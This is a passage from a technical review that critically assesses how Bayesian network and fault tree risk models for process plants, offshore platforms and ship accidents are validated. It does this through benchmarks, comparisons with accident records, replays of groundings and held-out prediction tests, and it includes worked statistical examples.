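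A benchmark exercise with Bayesian networks could also separate the sources of disagreement between teams. Lauridsen and colleagues could hardly distinguish the effect of a team's model from the effect of its list of causes, because each team had broken the accidents down differently. The coordinators of a new exercise could first let each team build its own network, then give all teams the same diagram and ask only for the probabilities. If the results still varied widely, the probabilities would be the main source of disagreement. Even having two groups of experts fill in the same probability tables would give a first measure of reliability with little effort.

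### Comparing a network with its own fault tree

In process safety papers, analysts often convert a fault tree into a Bayesian network, run both and report that the results match, but this comparison only resembles a benchmark. Khakzad and colleagues made one for the propane system in the first section.

A small case shows why the numbers have to match. Suppose a system fails if either of two independent valves fails, with probabilities a and b. The fault tree's OR gate gives:

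P(failure) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab

In the network, the table for "system fails" contains 0 for the row in which both valves work and 1 for the other three rows. Adding up the rows gives:

P(failure) = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b + ab = a + b − ab

The two expressions are identical for every a and b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, both methods give 0.28. If the real valves fail one-tenth as often, the true probability is 0.0298, but both methods still give 0.28 because the analyst has used the same wrong inputs in each. Both methods would also agree if the analyst had forgotten a third valve in the system.

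The comparison is useful for verification. If the analyst had entered an AND gate's table by mistake, the network would give 0.02, and the mismatch would expose the error. A mismatch can also reveal an approximation in the fault tree calculation, because some analysts add the probabilities of rare failures, which here gives 0.30.

The comparison also covers only the part of the model that the network and the tree share. When Khakzad and colleagues added an alarm that governed the operator's actions, the original tree had no figure to compare with the network's new result. The comparison therefore does not test the assumptions that distinguish the network from the tree.

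### The risk barometer

*Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) examines the risk barometer, a method for updating risk estimates while an oil and gas installation is running, and plans to validate it with several kinds of evidence. The barometer, which is not a Bayesian network, scores indicators of how well safety barriers are working, combines the scores as a weighted sum and converts the result into a probability that each barrier fails. A diagram linking causes, barriers and consequences then gives the current level of risk.

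The researchers applied the method to a floating oil production vessel where sand could wear away the riser, the pipe that brings oil up from the seabed. They listed questions about the method in advance, such as whether it identifies major accidents and whether its results resemble those of a recognised alternative. They then used the three checks that Suokas described in 1985: a reality check, a benchmark and a peer review.

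For the reality check, the researchers searched accident databases and the wider literature. One source attributed 36 per cent of offshore pipeline failures to corrosion. Another described a 2013 gas leak directly caused by sand production on the Norwegian platform Oseberg A. These findings are good evidence that the scenario is realistic but poor evidence that the method finds every important scenario, because the search terms included "erosion" and "corrosion" and the researchers kept only results relevant to their case. A search for riser failures of any cause could have found hazards that the barometer had missed.

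For the benchmark, the researchers compared the barometer with TEC2O, which two of them had devised to update leak frequencies. They simulated 87 technical, operational and organisational factors over a 25-year life because no real data covered the whole period. The two methods' curves rose and fell together, and most of their peaks coincided. However, both methods used similar indicators and weighted sums, and the researchers had generated the operational and organisational factors as waves, so the curves would tend to be similar anyway.

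In the comparison, the barometer gave a less stable and more pessimistic picture of the same simulated history. The researchers describe it as the more conservative method and suggest that this may help prevention. Without a record of leaks, nobody can tell whether it was suitably cautious or raised false alarms. The researchers concede that "a benchmark can rebut but not confirm the accuracy claim", but they also say in their conclusion that the close match validates the use of the barometer's indicators.

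In the peer review, experts from the oil company commented on the hazards, the barriers and the display of results, but they had also helped to develop the model in workshops. The researchers could not get feedback on how the model updates risk, so they discussed that part themselves, as a reviewer would.

The plan was still better than a single check chosen after the model was finished, because each check addressed a stated question and used a different source of information. A stronger plan would have used indicators and leak records from operating vessels, an alternative method from another research group, and reviewers who had not attended the workshops. The researchers would also have needed to state beforehand how far the two curves could diverge before they rejected the barometer.

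## Comparison with accident records

A count of real accidents can reveal an error that every team shares, which repeat analyses cannot. Analysts either compare the number of accidents a model predicts with the number that happened, or enter the circumstances of a known accident and check whether the network indicates that accident and its causes.

### Ferry collisions in the Gulf of Finland

*A framework for risk assessment for maritime transportation systems* (Montewka, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) presents a network for open-sea collisions in which another ship hits a ferry carrying passengers and vehicles. The ferry may flood and capsize, or it may lose its engines or steering and capsize in the waves. The network outputs a curve of the yearly probability of at least 10 deaths, at least 100 deaths and so on.

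In a traffic simulation, another ship hit a ferry an estimated 0.07 times a year, or once in 14 years. The estimate from accident statistics was 0.0075, or once in 133 years. The researchers could have used this ninefold difference to test the simulator. Instead, they assumed that the true frequency lay between the two estimates and entered the whole range into the network. That is a sensible way to express uncertainty, but nobody can now use the same statistics to test the network's collision frequency.

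The lower figure is also questionable. The researchers started from 0.2 collisions a year in the Gulf and halved this because a ship in a collision is equally likely to be the striking ship or the struck one. They then divided by ten for the share of ferries in the traffic and subtracted a quarter for the months of ice. But every collision between two ships includes a struck ship, so the halving looks like a mistake. Without it, the figure would be 0.015 and the gap would shrink to a factor of about five.

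Montewka and colleagues compared their curve of deaths with one based on ferry accidents in north-west European waters from 1978 to 1994, and reported good agreement for accidents with many deaths. The historical curve covers collisions, fires, groundings and other accidents, whereas the network covers only capsizing after a collision. None of the recorded capsizings followed a collision. The agreement may be evidence against the network, because a curve for collisions alone should lie well below the historical one if other causes account for all the recorded capsizings.

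A record from the Gulf alone would not have helped. If the collision frequency is in the middle of the researchers' range, and a struck ferry has the 1.8 per cent chance of flooding and capsizing that they estimated, one such loss would occur in the Gulf about every 1,400 years on average. A 17-year record would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of including such a loss.

The researchers also checked three quantities inside the network.

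| Quantity | Network | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a struck ferry floods and capsizes | 1.80% | 1.76% and 1.89% in two models that draw on accident data; 4.20% in a model of an Atlantic ferry |
| Chance of serious damage in a collision | 15% | 16% in a model based on accident statistics |
| Chance that at least 95% of those on board die, given flooding | 16% | 15% in records of 31 accidents |

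These comparisons are more informative than the one between the curves because each compares like with like. However, only the last uses individual accidents, and its 15 per cent is only about five of 31 cases. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 34 per cent. The network's formula for deaths was assumed rather than estimated from these records, so the match is weak evidence for it.

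The other comparisons are with models. The two models closest to the network are not fully independent of it, because some of their developers had also helped devise the event tree from which Montewka and colleagues took their network's initial structure.

The researchers did not define "good agreement" numerically. They accepted the Atlantic figure, which is more than twice their own, because it was of the same order of magnitude. They also wrote that they did not claim any "true numbers" for risk in the Gulf. The checks are reasonable by that standard, but they fall far short of what a ferry company would need to know its chance of losing a ship.

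### Ships hitting offshore platforms

For about two decades, the Norwegian offshore industry used a model called COLLIDE to estimate how often passing ships would hit platforms. The model uses fault trees, not a Bayesian network, and multiplies the number of passing ships by the probabilities that a ship is on a collision course, that its crew fails to change course, and that the platform fails to divert it.

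*Analysis Of The Main Challenges With The Current Risk Model* (Hassel, Utne and Vinnem, 2014) reports that the COLLIDE model was independently validated soon after its introduction. COLLIDE predicted 3.8 collisions for the validation period, compared with 3 on record and another in the following year. The prediction and the record at least concerned the same kind of event. The paper's description of the test does not mention whether the model's developers had already used those collisions to set its failure rates. If they had, some of the agreement would come from fitting the model to the same data.

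Three collisions are also too few for a precise test. They are compatible with any expected number from about 0.6 to 8.8, so COLLIDE could have overestimated the risk sixfold or underestimated it more than twofold and still have passed. Hassel and colleagues add that the validation tested the average over all installations in the area. An operator uses the model for one platform, and the test does not show whether COLLIDE can distinguish a dangerous location from a safe one.

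The same researchers later built a Bayesian network to replace COLLIDE and described it in *An allision risk model for passing vessels* (Hassel, Utne and Vinnem, 2020). An allision is an impact between a moving ship and a stationary object. In the abstract, they say the results are "aligned with industry expectations" and take this as a sign of satisfactory performance. Twenty years of COLLIDE results probably influenced those expectations, so agreement with them is a poor substitute for comparison with a count of impacts.

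Collisions involving ships that visit platforms to deliver supplies or do other work would give a better test. Hassel and colleagues report 26 collisions between visiting vessels and Norwegian installations in ten years, six of which could have caused a major accident. A count of 26 is compatible with an expected number from about 17 to 38, so comparing a model's prediction with this count could reveal an error of a factor of two.

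In process plants, Jones had even less data, with only one recorded failure at the factory to compare with the filter bag network. Jones kept the network's failure rate even though it was higher than the recorded rate. A comparison cannot validate a model if the modeller keeps the model's figure whatever the record shows.

### How much accident-free operation a test needs

If releases occur independently at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance of having none in T pump-years is:

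P(no release) = e^(−λT)

To reject a claimed rate at the 95 per cent level, an analyst needs enough release-free operation to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. That requires λT to equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3:

T ≈ 3/λ

For the pump's rate of 0.0065 releases a year, T is about 460 pump-years. If that time passes without a release, the analyst can reject the rate as too high. The table applies the same rule to rarer events.

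| Claimed yearly rate | Event-free unit-years needed to reject it | Time needed with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0065 | 460 | 4.6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 years |

The third row matters offshore because Norwegian rules require a platform's main safety functions, such as staying upright until everyone has left, to survive accidental loads with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. Hassel, Utne and Vinnem (2016), in *Allision risk analysis of offshore petroleum installations on the Norwegian Continental Shelf*, count two impacts by ships unconnected with the oil field in a couple of thousand installation-years. A submarine hit the Oseberg B platform in 1988, and a small cargo ship struck a Norwegian-operated platform in German waters in 1995. The COLLIDE validation, which presumably covered a wider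 area, counted more impacts.

Both impacts did limited damage, so the record contains no impact as severe as those the rule covers. By the formula, 2,000 installation-years without such an impact rule out only rates above about 1 in 670, which is 15 times the limit. The platforms could therefore be well within the limit or exceed it tenfold, and either would be consistent with the record.

Accident-free operation can show that a claimed accident rate is too high, but only accidents can show that it is too low, though sometimes very few are needed. The version of the pump network with every release probability divided by ten, which passed the three-axiom test, predicts 0.3 releases in 460 pump-years. If that prediction were correct, the chance of two or more releases would be under 4 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent if the true rate is 0.0065 releases per pump-year. A record of 460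 pump-years therefore has a good chance of revealing a tenfold error that sensitivity analysis could not detect.

Smaller errors take more data to detect. If the network predicts a rate of 0.0065 per pump-year and the true rate is twice that, the analyst needs about 1,400 pump-years of records for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For a predicted rate of 1 in 100,000 per unit-year, detecting a twofold error would take about 900,000 unit-years.

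### Pooling, missing reports and changing technology

Analysts can collect this many unit-years by pooling records from many plants or ships. Pooled records can test an average prediction, but they can hide errors for individual units. Suppose that half of 1,000 pumps are well maintained and leak at a rate of 0.001 per year, while the other half are poorly maintained and leak at 0.012 per year. A network that assigned 0.0065 to every pump would predict the total number of leaks correctly, but its rate would be more than six times too high for the well-maintained pumps and about half the true figure for the poorly maintained ones. Analysts can guard against this by grouping the pumps by predicted risk and comparing predicted with recorded leaks in each group, but each group then has fewer leaks.

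Pooled records may also contain less information than their size suggests. If one careless firm maintains 200 of the pumps, releases from those pumps will tend to cluster, so 200 pump-years of their records will contain less information than 200 independent pump-years.

Hierarchical Bayesian analysis gives each unit its own event rate but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, so a unit with few records gets an estimate close to the average. Khakzad, Khakzad and Khan used it to estimate the probability of offshore blowouts from leaks, blowout preventer failures, kicks (unwanted flows of fluid into a well) and other near accidents on various drilling rigs. Near accidents are much more common than blowouts, so they provide more data for the estimate. However, the analyst still has to assume how often a kick turns into a blowout, and the near accidents used to make the estimate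 can't also serve as an independent test of it.

Under-reporting makes a model look too pessimistic. If half of all releases go unreported, the records for 1,000 pump-years will show about 3 releases when a correct network predicts 6.5. A network that gave half the true probability would appear accurate. In the accident-free test, rejecting a release probability of 0.0065 per pump-year would take 920 pump-years without a reported release instead of 460.

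*Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases*, by Hassel, Asbjornslett and Hole, compares databases to estimate the number of missing ship accidents from 2005 to 2009. One of its methods is capture–recapture, which biologists use to count animals. Suppose one database lists 60 accidents, another lists 50, and 30 appear in both. The second database contains half of the accidents in the first. If it contains half of all accidents, its 50 entries imply a total of 100, although the two databases together list only 80. In practice, a serious accident is more likely to appear in both databases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Some of the paper's estimates allow for this dependence.

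Unreported accidents may also differ from reported ones. Dugan and Utne (2023), in *Evaluating Differences between Maritime Accident Databases*, compared databases to find out how much under-reporting depends on accident type and other factors. If crews report most collisions but few small fires, a network that correctly ranks fires as more common than collisions will appear to be wrong.

When technology changes, older accident records may no longer be relevant, but excluding them may leave too few for a comparison. Suppose better seals have halved the pump's release rate from 0.013 to 0.0065 per year. A thousand pump-years from before the change would contain about 13 releases, but a network that is correct for today's pumps would predict 6.5. Under that network, the chance of 13 or more releases would be only 1.6 per cent, so the analyst would reject a correct model. Hassel and colleagues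 raise a similar concern about COLLIDE. Its validation predates the requirement for ships to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their position and identity, as well as other changes in how crews navigate.

A new platform can also change the collision risk at its site. Analysts usually estimate this risk before construction from a year of AIS tracks around the site. In a 2016 study, Hassel and colleagues compared tracks from before and after seven Norwegian installations arrived and found that merchant ships changed course to pass at a safe distance. Estimates based on the earlier tracks were therefore too high. Counting impacts would have taken centuries to show this, but the researchers needed only two years of tracks for each site because they tested an input to the estimates that ships generate every day.

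### Replaying two groundings in the Adriatic

A replay needs only one accident, which makes it attractive when accidents are rare. In *The Development of a Bayesian Network Framework with Model Validation*, Vojković, Kuzmanić Skelin and colleagues (2021) replayed two groundings, both in good weather, using a 30-variable network for small passenger ships that run aground off Croatia. The *Zlatni Zal* grounded on the island of Šćedro in April 2017, and investigators blamed the captain's recklessness. The *Cicero* grounded near the Splitska vrata passage in September 2019 with 25 passengers aboard. According to the official report, the cause was a decision by the person in charge of the ship.

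The researchers entered facts from each accident report and calculated:

ΔP = P(grounding) − P(grounding | facts)

A negative result means that the facts raise the probability of a grounding by that many percentage points. The result was −2 per cent for the *Zlatni Zal* and −22 per cent for the *Cicero*. The researchers concluded that the network would have given a warning before both accidents.

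Any increase in the probability counted as a warning, because no minimum rise had been set. If a network's conditional probability tables were so poor that each set of facts was equally likely to raise or lower the probability, the network would still pass both replays one time in four.

The facts for the *Zlatni Zal* included the crew's situational awareness (their grasp of what was happening around the ship). Investigators can judge this afterwards, but a warning system would not have had this information before the grounding. The other facts concerned the weather, the sea and the date. Since conditions were favourable, situational awareness may well have produced the small rise.

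For the *Cicero*, the facts were the weather, wind, sea, visibility, season, day, time of day and whether the ship was in an area that needs special caution. None concerned the ship's condition or crew, so the network would have given the same warning to every small passenger ship that went through Splitska vrata that afternoon in the same conditions.

Vojković and colleagues devised a second measure to identify causes, based on Aleksandr Lyapunov's work on how fast nearby states of a system move apart. They first entered the known facts into the network and recorded how the probability of each unobserved factor changed. They then entered the grounding and recorded the further change. The measure selects factors whose harmful state becomes more probable at both steps.

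For the *Cicero*, the network selected only navigational error, which fits the official report. For the *Zlatni Zal*, it selected seven of the 21 factors the researchers had not entered: loss of control, human error, the condition of the person in charge, distractions, misuse of AIS, a breakdown and poor maintenance. Human error fits the finding of recklessness, but nothing in the official cause suggests a breakdown or poor maintenance. Since many of the network's variables concern people, a list of seven was likely to include at least one that fitted. The researchers nevertheless called the network's explanatory performance excellent.

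The measure can also miss a real cause. Suppose the pump has a release and the log records overpressure. Entering the overpressure leaves the probability of an aged seal at 0.10, because the two are independent until the release is entered. Entering the release then raises it to 0.40. The measure would still not select the aged seal, because its probability did not rise at the first step.

The two groundings may also have influenced the network indirectly. Both happened before the paper appeared, so they may be included in the accident statistics used to set the network's probabilities for weather, season and time of day. The experts who supplied most of the other probabilities may also have known about the groundings.

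### The missing safe voyages

A replay of accidents shows how often a network warns before an accident, but not how often it warns when no accident follows. A network that always gave a warning would therefore score 100 per cent. In the pump example, suppose an operator issues a warning whenever the network calculates a yearly probability of release above the average of 0.0065, which happens if the seal has aged, the line goes over pressure or both. In a replay of past releases, warnings would precede 87 per cent of them. But the network would give warnings in 14.5 per cent of all pump-years, with about 25 false warnings for every one that came before a release.

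Some false alarms are unavoidable. A network's updated probabilities, averaged over all the conditions it allows for, must equal its starting probability. Facts that affect the risk will therefore raise it for some voyages and lower it for others, and most voyages with a raised risk will still end safely. Replays of shipping accidents or process disasters, such as the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, don't show how often false alarms occur unless analysts also replay safe voyages or ordinary days at similar plants.

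Building a network from accidents alone leads to a related problem. Yıldız, Uğurlu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Accident Network Model for Predicting Marine Accidents in Narrow Waterways*, used reports on 240 accidents in the Istanbul Strait from 2004 to 2021. They set the probability of each root cause to the share of these accidents in which it appeared. Five experts supplied the other probabilities.

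The network gave accident probabilities of 30 to 40 per cent before the researchers entered details of a particular ship. For a 22-year-old cargo ship travelling at night, it gave a 75 per cent chance of a collision in one sector. About 50,000 ships pass through the strait each year, so 240 accidents in 18 years amount to about one accident per 3,750 passages. If the network's starting probabilities applied to ordinary passages, the strait would have at least 15,000 accidents a year instead of about 13.

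Yıldız and colleagues explain that the probabilities are high because the network uses only past accidents, though they also point to the strait's real dangers. They classed a passage as high-risk at any probability of 60 per cent or more. The figures are hard to interpret even as shares of accidents by type. For ships passing through one sector, the initial probabilities of collision, contact with an object, grounding and sinking add up to 152 per cent, which would require many accidents to be of more than one type.

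The researchers supported their results with earlier studies that had found the same sectors of the strait to be the most dangerous. Some of the researchers had written two of those studies, which also covered accidents in the strait, so the findings probably rest on many of the same records. The agreement could support ranking the sectors by number of accidents, but not the probability of an accident for a particular ship.

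Counts of safe passages would help even with simple comparisons. Yıldız and colleagues cite a finding that 64 per cent of accidents in the strait happen at night, and their network favours daytime passage for the cargo ship. A night passage is about 1.8 times as risky as a daytime one if half of all passages take place at night, but equally risky if 64 per cent do. The traffic controllers whom the network is meant to help probably already have records of when ships pass.

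## Prediction tests on accidents left out of training

Researchers now have datasets of hundreds or thousands of ship accidents, so they can train a network on most of each dataset and test it on the rest. They have used these datasets mostly to predict an accident's severity or type, given that one has happened.

### Learning severity from accident reports

*Bayesian network modelling and analysis of accident severity in waterborne transportation* (Wang and Yang, 2018) uses 229 Chinese investigation reports from 1979 to 2015, covering 350 ships in coastal waters and on inland waterways. Wang and Yang recorded 20 factors for each ship, such as its type, age, speed and location. They sorted the outcomes into four classes: minor (20.6 per cent of ships), major (14.1), critical (20.6) and catastrophic (44.7).

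If all 20 factors were parents of severity, its table would have to cover nearly two billion combinations. Wang and Yang therefore reversed the arrows. In a naive Bayesian network, the outcome is the only parent of every factor, and the software works back from the factors to the outcome:

P(severity | factors) ∝ P(severity) × P(factor 1 | severity) × … × P(factor 20 | severity)

The sign ∝ means that the software rescales the four products so that they add up to one. These tables are small enough to fill from 350 ships. However, the method treats the factors as independent once the severity is known, so it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose 40 per cent of accidents are very serious and fog is twice as common in those as in the rest. Fog then doubles the odds that an accident is very serious, which raises the probability to 57 per cent. If the file also records poor visibility, which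 occurs exactly when there is fog, a naive network doubles the odds again and gives 73 per cent.

An augmented naive network reduces this problem by allowing arrows between factors, for example from fog to visibility. It also has larger tables, so it can fit past accidents more closely without predicting new ones any better. Wang and Yang controlled the number of arrows with a coefficient, which they set at 0.3. This setting affects the search for arrows roughly as if the file held about 1,170 ships (350/0.3), so the network gained more arrows than 350 ships would normally justify.

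Wang and Yang compared the two networks by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve for each severity class against the rest. For a yes-or-no outcome, this area equals the C-statistic, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The naive network scored between 0.77 and 0.84, and the augmented one between 0.86 and 0.93. Wang and Yang call these scores "degrees of fit", which seems accurate because they describe no data split or cross-validation and apparently scored the networks on the same ships used to train them.

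A network can score well on its training data even if it has learned nothing useful. By a rough calculation, if the 20 factors had no connection with severity, a naive network trained on 350 ships would still score around 0.7 on those ships, because some of the 45 free probabilities it estimates for each severity class would fit chance differences between the classes. On new ships it would score 0.5. The real factors surely carry some information about severity, but the published figures do not show how much of the 0.93 would remain on new accidents.

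In *Analysis of factors affecting the severity of marine accidents*, Cao, Wang and colleagues used a larger dataset of 1,294 ships, taken from the reports of seven national agencies for 2000 to 2019. They trained a tree-augmented network, in which each factor can have one other factor as a parent besides the outcome. The areas under the curve for the three severity classes were between 0.74 and 0.80. Five experts then identified arrows they considered unrealistic, and after the researchers deleted these, the areas rose to between 0.87 and 0.91.

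Cao and colleagues mention no separate test set for these scores. If they scored both versions on the training records, the rise is puzzling, because a network with fewer arrows usually fits those records less well. The same rise on held-out accidents would have been good evidence for the experts' judgement.

### Tests on other accidents

Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk analysis of maritime accidents along the main route*, collected data on 413 accidents from 2010 to 2017 on the sea route between China and Venice, including pirate attacks and hijackings, and divided them at random into a training set and a test set. They built four versions of a network, each with different arrows between its variables, to classify accidents as very serious, serious or less serious. The four versions classified 66.3, 72.3, 78.3 and 85.5 per cent of the test accidents correctly.

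They also published the recall for each class (the share of its accidents that the network found) and the precision (the share of the network's predictions of that class that were right). These figures fit a test set of 83 accidents, about a fifth of the file, with 20 very serious, 41 serious and 22 less serious. The best version classified 71 correctly, many more than the 41 (49 per cent) that the simplest rule, calling every accident "serious", would have got right.

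Jiang and colleagues report that the best version of the network found 56.7 per cent of the very serious accidents, which is 17 out of 30, but their other figures imply 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent. The mistake understates the network's performance.

The overall score of 85.5 per cent is probably a little too high, because they used the same 83 accidents to choose the best of the four versions. Chance typically shifts a score by about four percentage points in a test of this size, and the version that scored highest probably benefited from it. A third set of accidents, used only once after the choice, would have removed this bias. They used tenfold cross-validation only to put the factors in order before the software learned the arrows. The bias is probably small compared with the 36-point lead over the simple rule.

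A more basic problem is that the network's published probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Before anything is known about an accident, the network gives a 24.2 per cent probability that it is very serious. The probabilities for the separate accident types, weighted by how common each type is, should average to this figure. The published ones are 61 per cent for collisions, 72 for hijackings, 28 for strandings, 23 for pirate attacks and 21 for contact with an object. Even if no accident in the remaining category is very serious, their weighted average is still 36 per cent. At least some of these figures must be wrong, although the network did well in the prediction test.

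Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Process safety enhancement in maritime operations*, trained a network on 549 accidents from 2016 to 2023 involving the waters or ships of 15 countries in an Asia-Pacific trade agreement. They tested it on 20 other accidents and report a success rate of 95 per cent. However, they counted a success whenever the facts of the accident raised the probability of the correct severity class more than that of any other class. If the facts changed the probabilities of a very serious, serious and less serious accident from 70, 20 and 10 per cent to 60, 22 and 18, this rule would treat "less serious" as the network's prediction, even though that class is still the least probable.

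The selection of the 20 cases also raises doubts. Wang and colleagues tried test sets of 10, 20 and 30 accidents and chose 20 partly because it reached "the desired outcomes more quickly". They say the cases date from between 2011 and 2016, but the two they describe in detail, a collision off Western Australia and the sinking of the cargo ship *Huilong*, both happened in 2005. They also do not compare the result with a baseline. In their introduction, they count 381 very serious accidents for the same region and years. If all of these are among the 549, always predicting "very serious" would be right for 69 per cent of the training file.

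Liao and colleagues (2023) had the largest dataset but one of the smallest tests. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Maritime Accident Scenarios Leveraging Bayesian Network Techniques*, they trained a network on 5,660 accidents worldwide from 2005 to 2020 and tested it on three from 2021. The network gave probabilities of 75.1, 38.0 and 44.4 per cent to the types of accident that had occurred, and the researchers counted all three as correct predictions. If those probabilities were accurate, the network would get all three right only 13 per cent of the time, so the result may have been due to luck. Holding back a fifth of the dataset would have provided more than 1,100 test accidents.

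Cao and colleagues tested their network on a single accident left out of training, the grounding of the chemical tanker *Key Bora* off the Isle of Skye in March 2020. The network gave the correct class, "less serious", a probability of 74.6 per cent, up from 25.8 per cent before they entered any facts about the accident. Entering the grounding alone would have raised it to 41.9 per cent, so the other facts also contributed to the increase. One case is too few to judge whether the network would do this regularly.

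Faishal, Waskito and colleagues (2025) had data on only 46 accidents for *Assessing the Accident Severity Level of Passenger Vessels in Indonesia*. They checked their network with three axioms but said they could not test its predictions because that would require setting aside some of the data. Leave-one-out cross-validation would have avoided this problem by training the network on 45 accidents, predicting the remaining one, and repeating this until all 46 had been predicted. Half the accidents were very serious, so always predicting that class would give 23 correct answers. A network that only guessed between two equally likely answers would have about a 3 per cent chance of getting 30 or more right, so even 46 accidents could have been enough to detect a fairly strong ability to predict.

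A leave-one-out test could also have revealed overconfidence. The published percentages imply that only one of the 46 ships was at anchor and that its accident was "serious", so the network gives a 100 per cent probability that any accident at anchor will be serious. In the test, the network would have had to predict that accident without data on any other ship at anchor.

| Study | Training records | Outcome | Accidents outside training | Result | Simple baseline |
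|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yang | 350 ships | Severity, four classes | None described | Areas of 0.86–0.93, apparently on training data | Area of 0.5 |
| Cao and colleagues | 1,294 ships | Severity, three classes | 1, from a later year | 74.6% for the correct class | 25.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | About 330 accidents | Severity, three classes | 83, chosen at random | 85.5% correct | 49% correct |
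| Wang and colleagues | 549 accidents | Severity, three classes | 20, said to be from earlier years | 95% by a looser rule | None given |
| Liao and colleagues | 5,660 accidents | Accident type | 3, from a later year | 38–75% for the correct type | None given with the test |
| Faishal and colleagues | 46 accidents | Severity, three classes | None | Axioms only | 50% correct |

Some papers also repeat accuracy scores without the details needed to interpret them. *Hybrid analysis of causal factors of marine accidents in ports* (2026), by Sanal, Boran and colleagues, lists results from earlier research, including 84 per cent accuracy for a 2025 network of open-sea accidents by Qu and colleagues, and 87 per cent for a 2022 network by Ghasemi and colleagues that estimates the likelihood of accidents in the process industries. It does not explain how either team tested its network or give the frequency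 of the most common outcome. An accuracy of 87 per cent is impressive if half the cases ended in an accident, but poor if only 5 per cent did, because always predicting no accident would then be 95 per cent accurate. *A bayesian network approach to ship safety assessment* (2026) combines machine learning with expert opinion, and its abstract cites case studies as validation but gives no score.

### Accuracy, the Brier score and skill

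If 5 per cent of accidents are very serious, a forecaster who always predicts "not very serious" is right 95 per cent of the time without finding a single very serious accident. The Brier score avoids this problem by grading the probabilities themselves:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the predicted probability for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A constant forecast of 5 per cent scores 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475, and a network has to score below this to be of any use. The skill score expresses the improvement as a fraction:

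Skill = 1 − (Brier score of the network / Brier score of the baseline)

A perfect network has a skill of 1, one that only equals the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill.

The next table applies these measures to an invented set of 1,000 accidents, of which 50 are very serious. Two networks classify the same 100 accidents as high-risk, and 32 of these are very serious, compared with 18 of the other 900. The first network gives the correct probabilities for the two groups, 32 and 2 per cent, while the second exaggerates the difference, giving 80 and 0.5 per cent.

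| Forecast | Accuracy | C-statistic | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 95.0% | 0.50 | 0.0500 | −0.05 |
| Always 5% | 95.0% | 0.50 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 32% or 2% | 95.0% | 0.78 | 0.0394 | 0.17 |
| 80% or 0.5% | 91.4% | 0.78 | 0.0626 | −0.32 |

The first network and a constant forecast have the same accuracy, because neither ever gives a probability above 50 per cent. Both networks rank the accidents in the same order, so they have the same C-statistic, even though someone who took the second network's probabilities literally would do worse than with no network.

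Wang and Yang, Cao and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all reported areas under the curve, and Jiang and colleagues also reported accuracy. Neither measure detects exaggerated probabilities, a particular danger for networks that count related factors twice. Jiang and colleagues could have calculated a Brier score from the same 83 test accidents, adding the squared errors for all three classes. If the test set had the same mix of classes as the whole file, always forecasting each class's share of the file would score 0.64.

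A constant forecast is also the weakest reasonable baseline. A stricter one would predict severity from accident type alone. In all four networks that reported each factor's mutual information with severity (those of Wang and Yang, Jiang and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Faishal and colleagues), accident type had the highest value. If a network with 35 factors predicts severity no better than a table of severity by accident type, its users could use the table instead.

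### Inputs that already contain the outcome

Part of the success in predicting severity comes from overlap between the definitions of accident type and severity. Cao and colleagues class an accident as very serious if someone dies or disappears, the ship is lost or there is a major oil spill. Their network gives an 83.8 per cent probability of a very serious accident when the accident type is "capsize/sinking". A ship that has sunk will usually count as lost, so many accidents of this type are very serious by definition.

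Wang and Yang's severity classes depend on the ship's size. Under the Chinese rules they followed, a loss of one million yuan with no injuries is catastrophic for a ship under 500 gross tonnes, critical for one between 500 and 3,000, and only major for a larger one. A network that uses tonnage to predict severity is therefore partly learning the classification rules.

Liao and colleagues predicted the type of accident from inputs that included its severity and whether anyone had died. Because these inputs are known only after an accident, a ship's officer could not use such a network to foresee one, though an investigator might use it to fill gaps in old records.

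Severity networks may be useful just after an accident. A coastguard who receives a distress call has to decide how many helicopters to send, and may know the ship's type, its position, the weather and whether the ship has collided or caught fire. A fair test of this use would give the network only the facts available in the first few minutes, and leave out those that investigators usually establish much later, such as whether the company had a poor safety culture.

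### Later years and other waters

A random split draws the test accidents from the same years, waters and reporting systems as the training accidents, so Jiang and colleagues' result applies to further accidents of that kind.

Even a random split can produce a misleading test if the records are not independent. Wang and Yang's 350 ships came from 229 reports, and 60 per cent of the ships were in collisions. If a researcher split such data by ship, one ship from a collision could be in the training set and another in the test set. The training data would then include the weather, the place and often the outcome of an accident the network was supposed to predict. Keeping all ships from the same accident in the same set prevents this. Several countries may also report on one accident, which is why Cao and colleagues removed duplicates while reducing 2,513 initial records to 1,294.

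Testing a network on accidents from later years is harder than testing it on a random split, and closer to how people would use it. Ships, rules and navigation equipment change, so patterns from 1979 may not hold in 2015, yet a random split of Wang and Yang's dataset would mix accidents from both years. The later-year tests by Cao and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues cover four accidents in total. Wang and colleagues instead used a network trained on recent accidents to classify older ones. That also tests whether patterns last, but it is further from practical use, since people need forecasts for future years.

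None of the six studies in the first table trained a network on one region and tested it on another. Differences between their datasets suggest that such a test would be demanding. Very serious accidents made up 24 per cent of Jiang and colleagues' dataset, 40 per cent of Cao and colleagues' and 50 per cent of Faishal and colleagues', although all three studies based their severity classes on those of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Some seas may be more dangerous than others, but the datasets also cover different kinds of accident. Pirate attacks make up 45 per cent of the Jiang dataset, while the Faishal dataset covers only accidents to larger passenger ships that Indonesia's safety committee investigated.

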